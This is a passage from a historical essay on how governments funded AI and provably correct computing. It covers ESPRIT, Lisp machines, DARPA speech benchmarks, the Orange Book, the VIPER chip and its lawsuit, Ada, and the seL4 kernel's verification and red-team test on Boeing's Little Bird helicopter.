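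ProCoS had no commercial product, and the Transputer soon disappeared from the market. The project left much of the proof work to people, whereas a later German project, Verisoft, required a computer to check its proofs. Bowen and colleagues name two lasting results, both theoretical: Duration Calculus, the logic used for requirements like the burner's, and Unifying Theories of Programming, a framework for relating different kinds of programming language. Researchers have applied Duration Calculus to tram signalling and to timing requirements in cars. It was not in the original proposal, but was sketched on a whiteboard by three researchers at a project meeting in 1990.

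That is a good argument for funding able people with few conditions. It gives less support to the idea that a funder can order a verified system and get it on schedule, because the planned tower covered only small languages and case studies.

### Networks, standards and market share

The European Commission's *ESPRIT Results and progress 1991/92* (1992) lists 721 major results from the programme by mid-1992: 417 contributions to products or services, 72 contributions to international standards, and 232 tools or methods in use outside the programme. They include the ARM processor in Apple's Newton pocket computer and PCTE, a standard that lets programming tools from different makers work together. The count is generous, since a "contribution" can be large or small. The categories do not record whether anyone could check the resulting systems.

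Evaluators agreed most readily about cooperation. The first independent review board found joint work between companies and universities very beneficial and singled out the projects on standards. In 1992 another board found good technical results but wanted closer links between research and product development, especially in large companies, and fewer, well-focused areas. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Second Framework Programme for Research and Technological Development* (1992), which covered ESPRIT and other research programmes, suggested that the programmes mainly affected how European research was organised. It admitted that participants made too little use of the results and that the effect on competitiveness was hard to measure.

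The European Court of Auditors was harsher, according to Tech Monitor. It found that ESPRIT had failed to make Europe's electronics industry competitive. Europe bought 34 per cent of the world's integrated circuits but supplied only 9 per cent. The auditors partly blamed the choice of projects, many of which had gone ahead with little thought for marketing. Duarte also concludes that the industry was not much more competitive after a decade.

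The market figures show that ESPRIT missed its stated aim, but they can't be used to estimate how much worse Europe would have done without it. The first review board estimated that spending in the first phase, including the companies' half, equalled only 6 per cent of what European industry spent on information technology research. A programme of that size could hardly have reversed the industry's decline by itself. It could more plausibly create networks and standards, because a small sum can bring many companies together for that work. The evidence that ESPRIT succeeded is strongest in those two areas.

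### From supplying technology to getting it used

ESPRIT's managers responded to criticism by changing the programme's aims, and it never had a moment of failure like the one critics saw in Tokyo in 1992. The proportion of projects that built prototypes rose from 13 per cent in 1983 to 30 per cent in 1989. By the early 1990s the big electronics companies had less influence in Brussels than a decade earlier, and the programme openly abandoned "technology push" in its fourth phase. In a call of June 1995, nearly 38 per cent of participants came from industries that used information technology rather than made it.

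CORDIS's summary of the later evaluations, *ESPRIT programme*, describes this as a shift to a "demand-led, user-centred approach". The programme now paid companies to try existing methods as well as invent new ones. *Evaluation of workbenches* describes one such grant, which helped introduce CommonKADS to two technology companies.

Subsidised trials are still a mild form of demand. They lower the cost of trying a method, but a company that sees no benefit in proof can stop when the grant ends, unless a customer or a law requires it to continue. The Commission did not run a metro, so it could not require proof from a supplier as RATP did from Matra.

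The Community's Fifth Framework Programme began in 1998 and organised research around social and economic problems rather than particular industries. It merged ESPRIT and its sister programmes in telecommunications and networked services into a single programme called Information Society Technologies, and dropped the name ESPRIT.

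## Why commodity computers and statistical learning overtook the funded methods, 1987–2012

By the time the European Community retired the name ESPRIT in 1998, the best speech recognisers relied on statistics, and the main companies that had built computers specially for AI had gone bankrupt or left that market. Cheap general-purpose processors put the makers of special machines out of business, but did not make rules any harder to write. Over the same period, hand-written rules lost ground because they were laborious to maintain, while programs that learn from data kept improving as data and computing grew.

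### Ordinary processors catch up

A Lisp machine was a single-user computer with a processor built to run Lisp, the language of most American AI research. Engineers at MIT's AI laboratory, which DARPA funded almost entirely, had a prototype by 1974. They wanted one because shared computers gave their programs too little memory. The PDP-10 stored each element of a Lisp list as two 18-bit addresses, so a program could refer to no more than 2¹⁸, or 262,144, places in memory. Two companies founded in 1980, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), sold commercial versions, as did Texas Instruments and Xerox. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, puts the market at $200 million in 1986, with Symbolics holding 58 per cent.

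By then Sun Microsystems was selling general-purpose workstations that could also run Lisp. GigaMos Systems' *Gabriel Benchmarks*, a confidential sheet from late 1987, compares them with Lisp machines on the same programs. On Tak, a test of repeated function calls, the Symbolics 3600 took 0.60 seconds, a Sun 3 took 0.24 and the new Sun 4 took 0.08. On Boyer, which simplifies logical formulas much as a theorem prover does, they took 11.99, 6.58 and 3.40 seconds.

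These figures favour Sun, because its programs were highly optimised and the 3600 was a design from the early 1980s. On one numerical test, the Sun 3 was almost fifteen times slower than the Symbolics machine. GigaMos, which had bought the remains of LMI, also recorded 0.032 seconds on Tak for its unfinished Lisp machine. A special processor could still be the fastest, but buyers no longer chose one for its speed. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports that in 1988 a Symbolics 3600-series system cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun that ran Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000.

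The Lisp machine market collapsed quickly. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. Texas Instruments dropped its machines in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

Weinreb, one of Symbolics' founders, explains the company's failure in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*. Sun and its competitors could use the ever faster and cheaper processors that Intel, Motorola and IBM made, and Symbolics couldn't keep up. Customers also wanted a computer that ran their other software. Only one outside company, ICAD, built a product that ran solely on Symbolics machines. Weinreb also blames poor management, long office leases and DARPA's cuts of the late 1980s, because DARPA research grants had ultimately paid for many of the machines.

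Public funding sometimes kept suppliers on technology that was losing the market. General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, insisted that the company write its expert systems in C, a language that ran on ordinary computers. But according to Roland and Shiman, Teknowledge's second DARPA contract did not allow it to use the money to translate its main product from Lisp into C.

Logic programming offers a cleaner comparison, because researchers ran the same small Prolog programs on both kinds of hardware. Van Roy (1993) gives their average speeds relative to Prolog on a DEC-10 computer of 1977:

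| Prolog system | Processor | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| ICOT's PSI-II (1986) | Special | 16 |
| Quintus on a Sun 3/60 | Ordinary | 4 |
| Aquarius on the VLSI-BAM chip (1991) | Special | 72 |
| Aquarius on a DECstation 5000 | Ordinary | 71 |
| Parma on a MIPS workstation | Ordinary | 140 |

ICOT's inference machine was four times as fast as the Sun workstation. Five years later, the Aquarius compiler ran Prolog almost equally fast on a chip designed for the language and on an ordinary workstation with a slightly faster clock. The chip's special features had increased its speed by a factor of only 1.7.

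Better compilers produced larger speed gains. A running Prolog program must repeatedly check whether a variable already has a value. Special hardware makes each check quicker, whereas Parma's compiler analysed the program beforehand and left out many checks it could show were unnecessary. The analysis tripled the speed of small programs and doubled that of medium-sized ones. Van Roy warns against applying the benchmark results to large programs, but concludes that nothing in Prolog itself prevents it from running about as fast as conventional languages.

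Cheap processors account for the end of the Lisp machine companies and the small demand for ICOT's hardware, but not for the decline of the funded methods. If slow or expensive machines had been the main obstacle to reasoning with rules, expert systems and logic programs should have flourished in the 1990s, when anyone with a workstation could run them faster than ICOT's engineers had in 1986.

### Twelve rule changes a day

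XCON, the expert system that configured Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, was among the most profitable of its kind, so poor design is an unlikely explanation for its maintenance problems. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly twelve each working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so the company was rewriting it in a new language, RIME.

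The rules were hard to change because they affected one another. Suppose one rule puts a disk drive in the lowest free slot of a cabinet. The company then launches a cabinet whose lowest slot must hold a fan, and someone adds a rule for the fan. If the old rule applies first, the drive takes the fan's slot. Whoever adds the new rule has to find the old one and either change it or control the order in which they apply. The 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs, and although most pairs never interact, somebody has to know which ones do.

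This upkeep matters to a funder who wants verifiable AI, because a proof about XCON's behaviour would have covered only the rules as they were on one day. With a dozen changes a day, the company would have needed tools to repeat the proof automatically and a specification that was updated as its product catalogue changed.

All software needs maintenance, though, and some expert systems were worth the cost. Weinreb cites an estimate that American Express earned an annual return of 45 to 67 per cent on a system that helped its staff spot fraudulent card use. Roland and Shiman note that in 1994 the US Department of Commerce valued the world market for AI systems at about $900 million. But rules were expensive to maintain, which confined them to narrow, valuable tasks. This expense mattered more because people found another way to get knowledge into a computer.

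### How a score changed speech recognition

Speech recognition had a reputation for overselling itself. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories accused the field of attracting money with glamour and deceit. By 1976 DARPA had withdrawn all its support. When the agency returned to speech in the mid-1980s, its programme manager Charles Wayne made measurement the main protection against Pierce's charge.

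Texas Instruments recorded people reading sentences about naval resources that used 991 different words. Research teams received some of the recordings to build their systems, and the National Bureau of Standards then picked test sentences from the rest. From October 1987 it also supplied the scoring software, which counted wrong, missing and extra words. If a speaker says "turn right at the harbour" and the computer prints "turn write at harbour now", it has made three errors, one of each kind, on a five-word sentence, which is an error rate of 60 per cent.

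Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, describes the early rounds:

- In March 1987 the company BBN tested its system on 100 recorded sentences. Carnegie Mellon University followed about a month later with 100 others. There was no agreed scoring software yet.
- In October 1987 the best results had about 96 per cent of words correct. Counting extra words as well, the error rate was about 6.5 per cent. These systems used a grammar that limited which words could follow which. Without one, some got only about 20 per cent of words right.
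- In June 1988 the Bureau set the same 300 sentences, from 12 speakers, for systems trained on one person's voice and for those meant to understand anyone. Researchers had noticed that 8 of the 12 speakers were also in the data for developing general systems, so they agreed on a training set of 72 other people.

Carnegie Mellon's first entry, ANGEL, looked for features of speech that phoneticians had chosen by hand. A year later the university reported results for SPHINX, which used a statistical method called hidden Markov models. Such a model treats speech as a sequence of sounds that the computer can't observe directly. Each sound has some probability of producing a given pattern in the recording, and some probability of leading to each possible next sound. An algorithm estimates these probabilities from recorded speech, so nobody has to write rules for how an "r" sounds.

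A second set of probabilities helps the system choose between words that sound alike. Suppose "turn" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text, followed 200 times by "right" and once by "write". The estimated probability of "right" after "turn" is 0.2, and the probability of "write" is 0.001. The recording fits both words equally well, so the system picks "right", which is 200 times more likely. More text improves the estimates without anyone adding grammar rules.

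Much of the statistical approach came from Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, and many specialists resisted it. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, the language researcher Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and being sure that the approach "could not possibly be useful". About five years later, Moore was meeting Jelinek regularly at DARPA's events. In *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman (2010) credits him with helping to persuade the field to adopt statistical methods, and considers competitive testing of rival algorithms an even more important legacy.

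DARPA made the tests harder as systems improved. In 1992 it began moving to sentences based on the Wall Street Journal, and tests that winter used vocabularies of 5,000 to more than 20,000 words (Pallett et al.). By the late 1990s the teams were transcribing news broadcasts. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest error rate of 13.5 per cent, down from 16.2 per cent a year earlier. That is higher than the best rate of 1987 because broadcasts are much harder to transcribe than a thousand-word naval vocabulary read aloud. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear, read speech.

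A test like this can steer a field even when its sponsor doesn't know which method will win. DARPA's managers didn't have to settle the argument between phoneticians and statisticians. Because every team was tested on the same sentences, each could see how far behind it was and copy what had worked for the leaders, and a team whose elegant theory produced more errors could no longer say that its rivals had easier test material. Speech recognition became one of the few parts of Strategic Computing's AI work to beat its numerical targets.

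But the contest somewhat favoured statistical learning. IT History Society's *Frederick Jelinek* states that DARPA "imposed" IBM's research methodology on the teams, meaning shared goals, shared data and precise measurements. DARPA handed out hours of transcribed speech, which learning algorithms need for training, and additional recordings improved those algorithms much more than they improved a phonetician's rules.

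The score also counted only words, so a system earned nothing for explaining why it chose "right". A funder could use the same pressure to favour verifiability, for example by accepting only answers that come with a proof that a separate program can check. That would take more preparation than a speech test, because someone would first have to write the specification that each proof must meet. For a speech test, any careful listener can type out the correct answer.

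### Keeping neural networks alive

Most statistical recognisers of the 1990s were not neural networks, which had fallen out of favour around 1970 and revived in the 1980s. DARPA asked MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to assess neural networks, and the *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1988) found that they had produced impressive results on a small scale but were limited by the available hardware. DARPA then paid for research comparing them with conventional methods, but they did not become the centre of its AI programme.

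Canada gave neural-network research small but long-term support. In 1987 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funded by governments and private donors, helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to the University of Toronto. By the early 2000s most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods to neural networks, but in 2004 the institute started a programme under Hinton that brought together people still working on them, including Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. The programme cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, spent largely on meetings and collaboration.

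In 2012 Hinton and two students at Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest to name the objects in photographs. ImageNet worked much like DARPA's speech tests, with shared training data, hidden answers and published error rates. The network learned its own way of interpreting images from 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics cards made for video games. Its five guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Strategic Computing's vision projects had fallen further short of their goals than any other part of its AI work. Roland and Shiman write that the programme's machines could process the incoming data but had no algorithms that could interpret images as fast and accurately as people do.

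It would be unfair to conclude that a few hundred thousand Canadian dollars achieved more than Japan's whole Fifth Generation project, because people remember the unfashionable method that won and forget the others that small grants kept going. The method also depended on graphics chips, which the gaming industry had paid to develop, and on photographs from the internet. Canada's money kept a research community together until the chips and photographs were available, which was a more modest task than building a paradigm and cost less.

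### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, argued from such cases in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which can use more and more computing, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. In his view, building in that knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but the gains level off while computing keeps getting cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, vision and speech. For speech he cites a DARPA contest of the 1970s, but the tests that began in 1987 are stronger evidence because rival systems were scored in the same way on the same data.

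Expert systems fit this argument well. A faster computer applies the same 6,200 rules sooner and doesn't write the next one.

Sutton's lesson is compatible with logic, because proof search is a form of search, and ICOT's theorem prover had already made good use of hundreds of processors. The lesson for a funder who wants verifiability is to avoid methods that need specialists to write down everything the system knows, and to back ways of finding and checking proofs that improve with more computing. Specifications do not fit this approach easily, because they consist of human knowledge about what a system should do.

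Sara Hooker, then at Google, offered another explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if a rival idea is better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which ordinary processors did slowly. Graphics chips, originally designed for games, do many such multiplications at once. On this view, a verifiable method might look weak today only because nobody has built the right machine. A funder should then pay for hardware and programming tools, and not reject a method because it does badly on chips made for something else.

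Hooker's account explains the late success of neural networks better than it explains the defeat of the methods that governments funded in the 1980s. Lisp and Prolog had expensive machines built for them, while most neural network researchers used ordinary computers. Yet special circuits sped up Prolog by less than a factor of two, whereas graphics chips sped up neural networks by a factor of ten or more. The methods themselves may explain this difference. A logic program keeps branching and jumping around in memory, while a neural network repeats the same simple arithmetic, which is much easier to divide among many small processors.

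A fair test of the two explanations would run a learning method and a rule-based method on two kinds of hardware, one suited to each, with several budgets. If Sutton is right, the learning method will pull ahead on both kinds once the budget is large enough, whereas Hooker's explanation implies that the winner will depend on the hardware. Part of this experiment happened by accident in the 1990s, when rule-based programs got much faster without becoming much more capable, which favours Sutton's explanation.

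A funder can run a cheaper test before building any machine by giving a verification method ten times as much computing power and counting how many more properties it can prove.

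## How governments bought provably correct software and chips, 1983–2017

Defence ministries buy computers as well as research, so unlike the European Commission, they could make proof a condition of sale. The United States tried this first, for computers that held military secrets.

### Class A1 and its missing buyers

On 15 August 1983 the US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book because of its cover. It sorted computer systems into classes, from D at the bottom to A1, "verified design", at the top. A defence body then rated commercial products and published a list of the ratings, which the National Computer Security Center's *Rating Maintenance Phase Program* describes as widely cited in procurement.

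The higher classes enforced two rules. A program could read a file only if the program's clearance was at least as high as the file's classification, and it could write to a file only if the file's classification was at least as high as the program's clearance. The second rule protects against programs that have been tampered with. If a colonel runs a game that a spy has altered, the game has the colonel's clearance and can read secret files. Without the second rule, it could also copy them into an unclassified file for the spy to collect later. Together, the rules prevent information from moving to a lower classification.

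For class A1 a manufacturer had to supply:

1. a mathematical model of the security policy, with a proof that the model was consistent and sufficient to support the policy;
2. a formal specification of the part of the system that enforced the policy;
3. evidence that the specification obeyed the model, by formal proof wherever suitable tools existed;
4. an informal argument that the actual hardware and software matched the specification;
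5. a formal search for covert channels, which are ways to pass information without writing to a file.

In a simple covert channel, a program with access to secrets might fill the disk for one second to signal a 1 and leave space for one second to signal a 0. A program without that access tries to save a file each second, reading a failure as a 1 and a success as a 0. At one bit a second, the channel leaks a 56-bit encryption key, the American standard length at the time, in under a minute.

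The formal proof for class A1 covered only a system's design. The Orange Book described a proof of the source code as beyond the technology of 1983 and left it to a possible future class. A1 also required no security features that the class below it lacked, so a customer who paid more for A1 got only better evidence that the system was secure. The Orange Book warned that companies would have little reason to build such systems while people thought the systems served only national security.

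Only a few products reached A1. The first was Honeywell's SCOMP, a communications processor, in the mid-1980s. A local network from Boeing and a network processor from Gemini Computers followed in the 1990s.

Digital Equipment Corporation, the maker of the VAX computers and the owner of XCON, came close to adding a much more general product. Its engineers built a virtual machine monitor, a small program that lets one computer behave like several, each with its own operating system. Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that they aimed for A1 while keeping the standard interfaces and applications of Digital's two operating systems. A customer could run secret work in one virtual machine and unclassified work in another, with familiar software in both, and only the monitor needed the A1 evidence.

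Digital cancelled the monitor in about 1990, after trial customers had received it. The company expected too few sales to justify the cost of finishing and supporting it, and American export controls on such systems limited the market abroad. Steve Lipner, who had managed the work, discusses the reasons for the cancellation with Jaeger and Zurko in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (2012). The government had encouraged manufacturers to build verified systems but had not promised to buy any particular number of them.

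Ratings also went out of date quickly. Each evaluation covered one version of a product, and manufacturers revised their products so often that the National Computer Security Center had to set up a separate scheme to keep ratings current. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) concludes that the government and manufacturers invested heavily, but that people eventually largely abandoned both the criteria and the security model behind them. He presents this as a warning to policymakers who want to mandate better cybersecurity.

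### VIPER, level by level

MacKenzie observes in *Knowing Machines* that Europeans demanded proof more strongly for safety than for secrecy. In 1986 a British government advisory council suggested that proof should eventually be compulsory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people. By then the Ministry of Defence's laboratory at Malvern was well into its work on VIPER.

John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed VIPER to be simple enough to prove. It had no interrupts, the signals that let a device break into a running program, and it stopped whenever it detected an error. A single proof from the specification to the circuits was still out of reach, so the team described the chip at four levels and planned to prove that each matched the one above:

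- The top level gives the change that each instruction should make to the processor's stored values.
- The major-state level breaks an instruction into phases, such as fetching it and reading memory.
- The block level describes the main components and what each should do.
- The gate level describes the circuits in enough detail to manufacture the chip.

NASA later hired Computational Logic, the Texan company whose stack of proofs had inspired ProCoS, to examine the result. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, went through the links one by one:

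| Link | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top to major state | Cullyer proved it by hand. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University then proved it with HOL, a program that checks every step | Complete, after Cohn corrected the specification |
| Major state to block | Cohn considered a proof and gave up the approach for technical reasons | No proof |
| Top to block, directly | Cohn analysed every kind of instruction in HOL | Unfinished |
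| Block to gates | The Malvern team compared the two by simulation | Extensive checking, but no proof |

The one complete proof therefore linked the top level to a level that played no part in the rest of the argument. Cullyer's hand proof took three weeks, according to MacKenzie, while Cohn's took six months and more than a million steps. Cohn found that, in the major-state description, the processor tested the previous instruction for legality instead of the one it had just fetched. Cullyer's proof had missed this mistake. Nobody used that description to build the chip, so the chips did not contain the mistake, but the episode is good evidence for having a machine check long proofs.

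For the lowest link, the Malvern team used a method it called intelligent exhaustion. For example, a circuit might have 32 inputs and output 1 only when all of them are 1. Testing every combination would take 2³² runs, or about 4.3 billion. But if any input is 0, the output is 0 regardless of the others, so a simulator can treat the others as unknown. Thirty-two such runs, one for each input, plus one with every input at 1, cover every combination.

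Such testing is as decisive as a proof if someone shows that the chosen patterns cover every case. The team ran more than 6,000 patterns on VIPER and found errors that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed, but it never proved that the patterns covered everything. The method also works badly for addition, because every digit can affect the carry. Checking the carry from an n-bit adder takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, which is 64 for four bits and about 17 billion for 32. The team therefore checked the arithmetic unit as eight four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for how they fitted together. In 1989 it used a better tool to repeat the low-level checks on a later version of the chip, and confirmed everything except some comparison circuits that had too many inputs.

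The specification also had gaps. A 32-bit word can hold signed numbers up to 2,147,483,647. If a program adds 2 billion to 2 billion, the resulting bits stand for −294,967,296, so VIPER was supposed to stop. But its formal specification treated words as strings of bits and never defined which signed numbers they stood for, so nobody could use it to prove that VIPER stopped in exactly the right cases, or that a sum was correct when it did not stop. The specification's top level also left out several of the safety features that made the chip attractive, such as halting when the memory fails to respond.

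Cohn stopped work on the direct proof by May 1988, after more than seven million steps. Finishing it would have taken much more effort for little research interest, and HOL had no library of proved facts about strings of bits. Kershaw (1990), in *VIPER project*, wrote that the most obvious lesson was how much time and effort formal methods need. Most of the trouble had come from translating between notations, for example between the HOL description of the blocks and the version that the circuit-design tools could read. People had done this by hand, and nobody could prove that the two versions meant the same thing.

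### The lawsuit over a word

VIPER went on sale while Cohn was still working. In 1988 Charter Technologies, a small English company, contracted with the Ministry of Defence to sell and support its software tools. An advertisement that year promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification, and the technical press reported that mathematicians had shown that the design had no faults. In April a defence minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to go into critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

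Cohn began to warn that the words "proof" and "verified" could create false confidence, because even a finished proof could not show that the specification expressed what the designers wanted, or that a physical chip matched its design. In September 1989 Charter's managing director learned that Computational Logic was preparing a critical report. By the time the draft reached Malvern, Cullyer, who had left the laboratory, had written "agreed" in the margin many times. Computational Logic could be seen as a rival because it was developing its own verified processor, so the agreement of Cullyer, VIPER's chief designer, carries more weight than the report's verdict alone.

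Charter sued the ministry in the High Court in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this, and Charter went into liquidation before a judge heard the case. In May the ministry told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", that nobody had found an error in the design, and that VIPER was still the best processor available for safety-critical work. The ministry added that none of its own safety-critical systems used VIPER (Hansard (1991)).

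Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, defended VIPER on different grounds. He argued that if only a formal derivation counts as a proof, most of mathematics is unproved, because mathematicians convince one another with much less formal arguments. That is a fair description of mathematics, but it does little to defend the advertisement. The VIPER team itself described the proof as partial, and a customer who reads that a proof exists will assume it is complete.

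VIPER was already selling poorly before the dispute, so the dispute probably did not ruin its sales. MacKenzie reports that customers were reluctant to give up processors they knew, even ones with known bugs, and that VIPER was too simple and slow for many uses. By the time of the lawsuit, one defence project had adopted it, and its only civilian use was in a signalling system for Australian level crossings. The state had paid to invent a verifiable chip and licensed a company to sell it, but government policy prohibited the ministry from requiring its contractors to use it, and the state's own departments mostly did not buy it.

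In April 1991 the ministry issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55, which required evidence rather than a particular product. For the software most critical to safety, suppliers had to provide formal proof that the program implemented its specification. The standard defined formal proof as a sequence of logical formulas, each following from earlier ones or from the axioms, and ranked it above a "rigorous argument" of the kind found in scientific journals. Such a definition would have helped Charter's customers three years earlier. The standard also allowed exceptions, and in the 2000s the ministry moved to rules that let suppliers choose how to show that a system was safe.

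### One language for every weapon

America's largest purchasing rule for software required a common programming language rather than proof that programs were correct. In the 1970s the Pentagon was paying to maintain programs in hundreds of languages and dialects, so it held a competition to design a single one. A French team won, and the Pentagon named the language Ada. From the mid-1980s it required Ada for new military systems, and in 1990 Congress extended the rule, effective June 1991, to all Defense Department software where Ada was cost-effective.

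Ada catches many errors that other languages of the time let through. A programmer can declare that a speed must lie between 0 and 80, and if a calculation produces 95, the program reports an error instead of continuing. But this check happens while the program runs and does not prove that 95 will never occur. In June 1996 Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch because Ada software from the older Ariane 4 tried to store a number too large for 16 bits. The program detected the error, but the engineers had given it no useful way to respond. SPARK, a restricted version of Ada that British researchers developed with defence ministry money, lets engineers prove beforehand that such an error cannot happen.

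The Pentagon withdrew the Ada rule in April 1997. Early Ada compilers had been slow and expensive, and managers often got exemptions. More importantly, the commercial software market had outgrown the military one, so the Pentagon increasingly wanted to buy ordinary products, which companies wrote in C and C++. A National Research Council panel had recommended keeping the rule for software in weapons and combat systems, where Ada was well established. The Pentagon dropped it there too and left the choice of language to each project.

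The rule produced Ada programmers, compilers and long-lived systems, and the language is still used in aircraft and railways. But Ada did not become the normal choice outside those fields. The whole industry might have followed the Pentagon's lead in the 1960s, but by the 1990s the Pentagon was a minority customer asking for something most other customers did not want.

### A kernel small enough to prove

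An operating system's kernel is the part with complete control of the computer. It decides which program runs and which memory each program may access, so an error in it can defeat every other protection. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, announced that they had proved a kernel called seL4 correct down to its C code, a step the Orange Book had left to the future.

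The team wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, then a more detailed design, then the C program. It proved that the C program could do only what the design allowed, and that the design could do only what the specification allowed. The railway proof from the Alvey years has the same structure, but the kernel proof needed hundreds of properties comparable to "no two trains are in the same section". For example, every record of who may use a piece of memory must point to memory that exists. Every operation has to preserve all of them.

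Klein and colleagues gave these figures:

| Item | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| Assembly code, outside the proof | 600 lines |
| Proof | about 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| The whole proof | about 20 person-years |
| Tools and libraries, as part of those 20 | 9 person-years |

Each line of C therefore needed about 23 lines of proof, and the proof took nine times as much work as the kernel. The team expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take about six person-years, because the tools and libraries now existed. AI systems that write proofs may reduce that work much further.

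Testing and early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. The figures show how many errors can remain after ordinary use by competent people. The kernel was still a research prototype, so they can't be used to estimate how many errors a mature commercial product contains.

The first proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for one type of processor by proving that the machine code matched the C code. Other proofs showed that the kernel stops one program from altering or reading another's data without permission. These proofs don't cover leaks through timing, one of the problems that A1's covert-channel analysis was meant to find. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, is a weakness in most modern processors that leaks secrets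 this way.

Isabelle, the proof checker used for seL4, also began at Cambridge and belongs to the same family as HOL. Cohn had no library about strings of bits, but the Australian team had the time and money to build what it lacked. The team also avoided VIPER's worst difficulty, because a program translated the C code into Isabelle's logic and the whole chain of reasoning stayed in one system. So public money for VIPER helped this line of tools more than it helped the chip.

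### Attackers on board

From 2012 to 2017 DARPA ran High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether such methods could protect real vehicles. Kathleen Fisher started the programme. Its aircraft included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Little Bird had a flight computer and a mission computer. The mission computer handled the camera and communications and sent routes to the flight computer.

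The engineers put seL4 on the mission computer and divided the existing programs into compartments, without trying to prove all of this software correct. The camera's software still ran under Linux, an ordinary operating system with millions of lines of unverified code, but inside a virtual machine. seL4 let the virtual machine send messages only along routes the designers had specified. Other teams rewrote important components in languages that rule out common errors and used models of the whole system to check how the parts fitted together.

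DARPA also hired professional attackers, known as a red team. Before the changes, Fisher said, they could have taken over the helicopter almost as easily as breaking into a home Wi-Fi network. In the summer of 2015 they tried again:

1. They had six weeks with the system and knew far more about it than a real enemy would.
2. They began with control of one compartment, the Linux virtual machine, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded.
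3. They would win if they could get from there to the flight controls or disrupt the rest of the system.

The attackers could damage the software in their own compartment but failed to get out of it. In February 2017 Little Bird flew near Boeing's plant in Mesa, Arizona, while malicious camera software and a virus from an infected memory stick attacked the mission computer. Klein and colleagues reported that the attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight. The safety pilot on board did not touch the controls.

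Starting the attackers on the inside made this a much harder test than asking them to break in from outside. It was also a fair test of separation between programs, the property that the kernel's proof covers. But one team's failure over six weeks does not show that nobody could succeed. Separation also did not protect the helicopter against every danger. A correct kernel will still deliver a bad route from a permitted source, and it cannot detect a false navigation signal.

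The before-and-after comparison also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the proof, because the engineers introduced the compartments and the verified kernel together. An unverified kernel with the same compartments might have survived those six weeks too. Giving the red team both versions would have better tested whether proof was worth its price.

Fisher later became chief executive of ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) credits HACMS with proving that formally verified software can be made "meaningfully secure". That is a reasonable reading of the evidence on separation between programs on a vehicle, though ARIA has good reason to view the programme favourably.

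### Why it worked the second time

Digital's monitor and seL4 were both small. Both isolated programs from one another and let customers keep large amounts of ordinary software. Digital's engineers had therefore found a workable design about 25 years before the helicopter test. The projects differed mainly in their proofs and their customers. Digital's proof covered the design, while better tools let the seL4 team extend its proof to the code. DARPA also had vehicles to protect and paid engineers to fit the kernel into them, whereas Digital had to hope that enough customers would buy its monitor.

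Small size was not enough by itself. VIPER was also small, but users had to give up faster processors and existing software to get its guarantees. With seL4, they could keep running Linux for the camera and accept the restrictions only where a failure would be dangerous, so most of the system avoided the performance penalty.

The choice of property to prove also mattered. The requirement that the camera program cannot write to the flight controller's memory stays the same when somebody updates the camera program. seL4's specification could therefore stay fixed for years, whereas XCON's rules changed every working day. VIPER's instructions were also stable, but its specification omitted features that safety engineers cared about.

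Adversarial examination helped in both periods, but how much it helped depended largely on timing. Brock and Hunt examined VIPER after companies had begun to sell it, so their findings became grounds for a dispute. The red team attacked Little Bird before anyone had bought a protected version, when a failure would have meant more work for the engineers. The A1 rating also required penetration testing, but passing it could not create a market.

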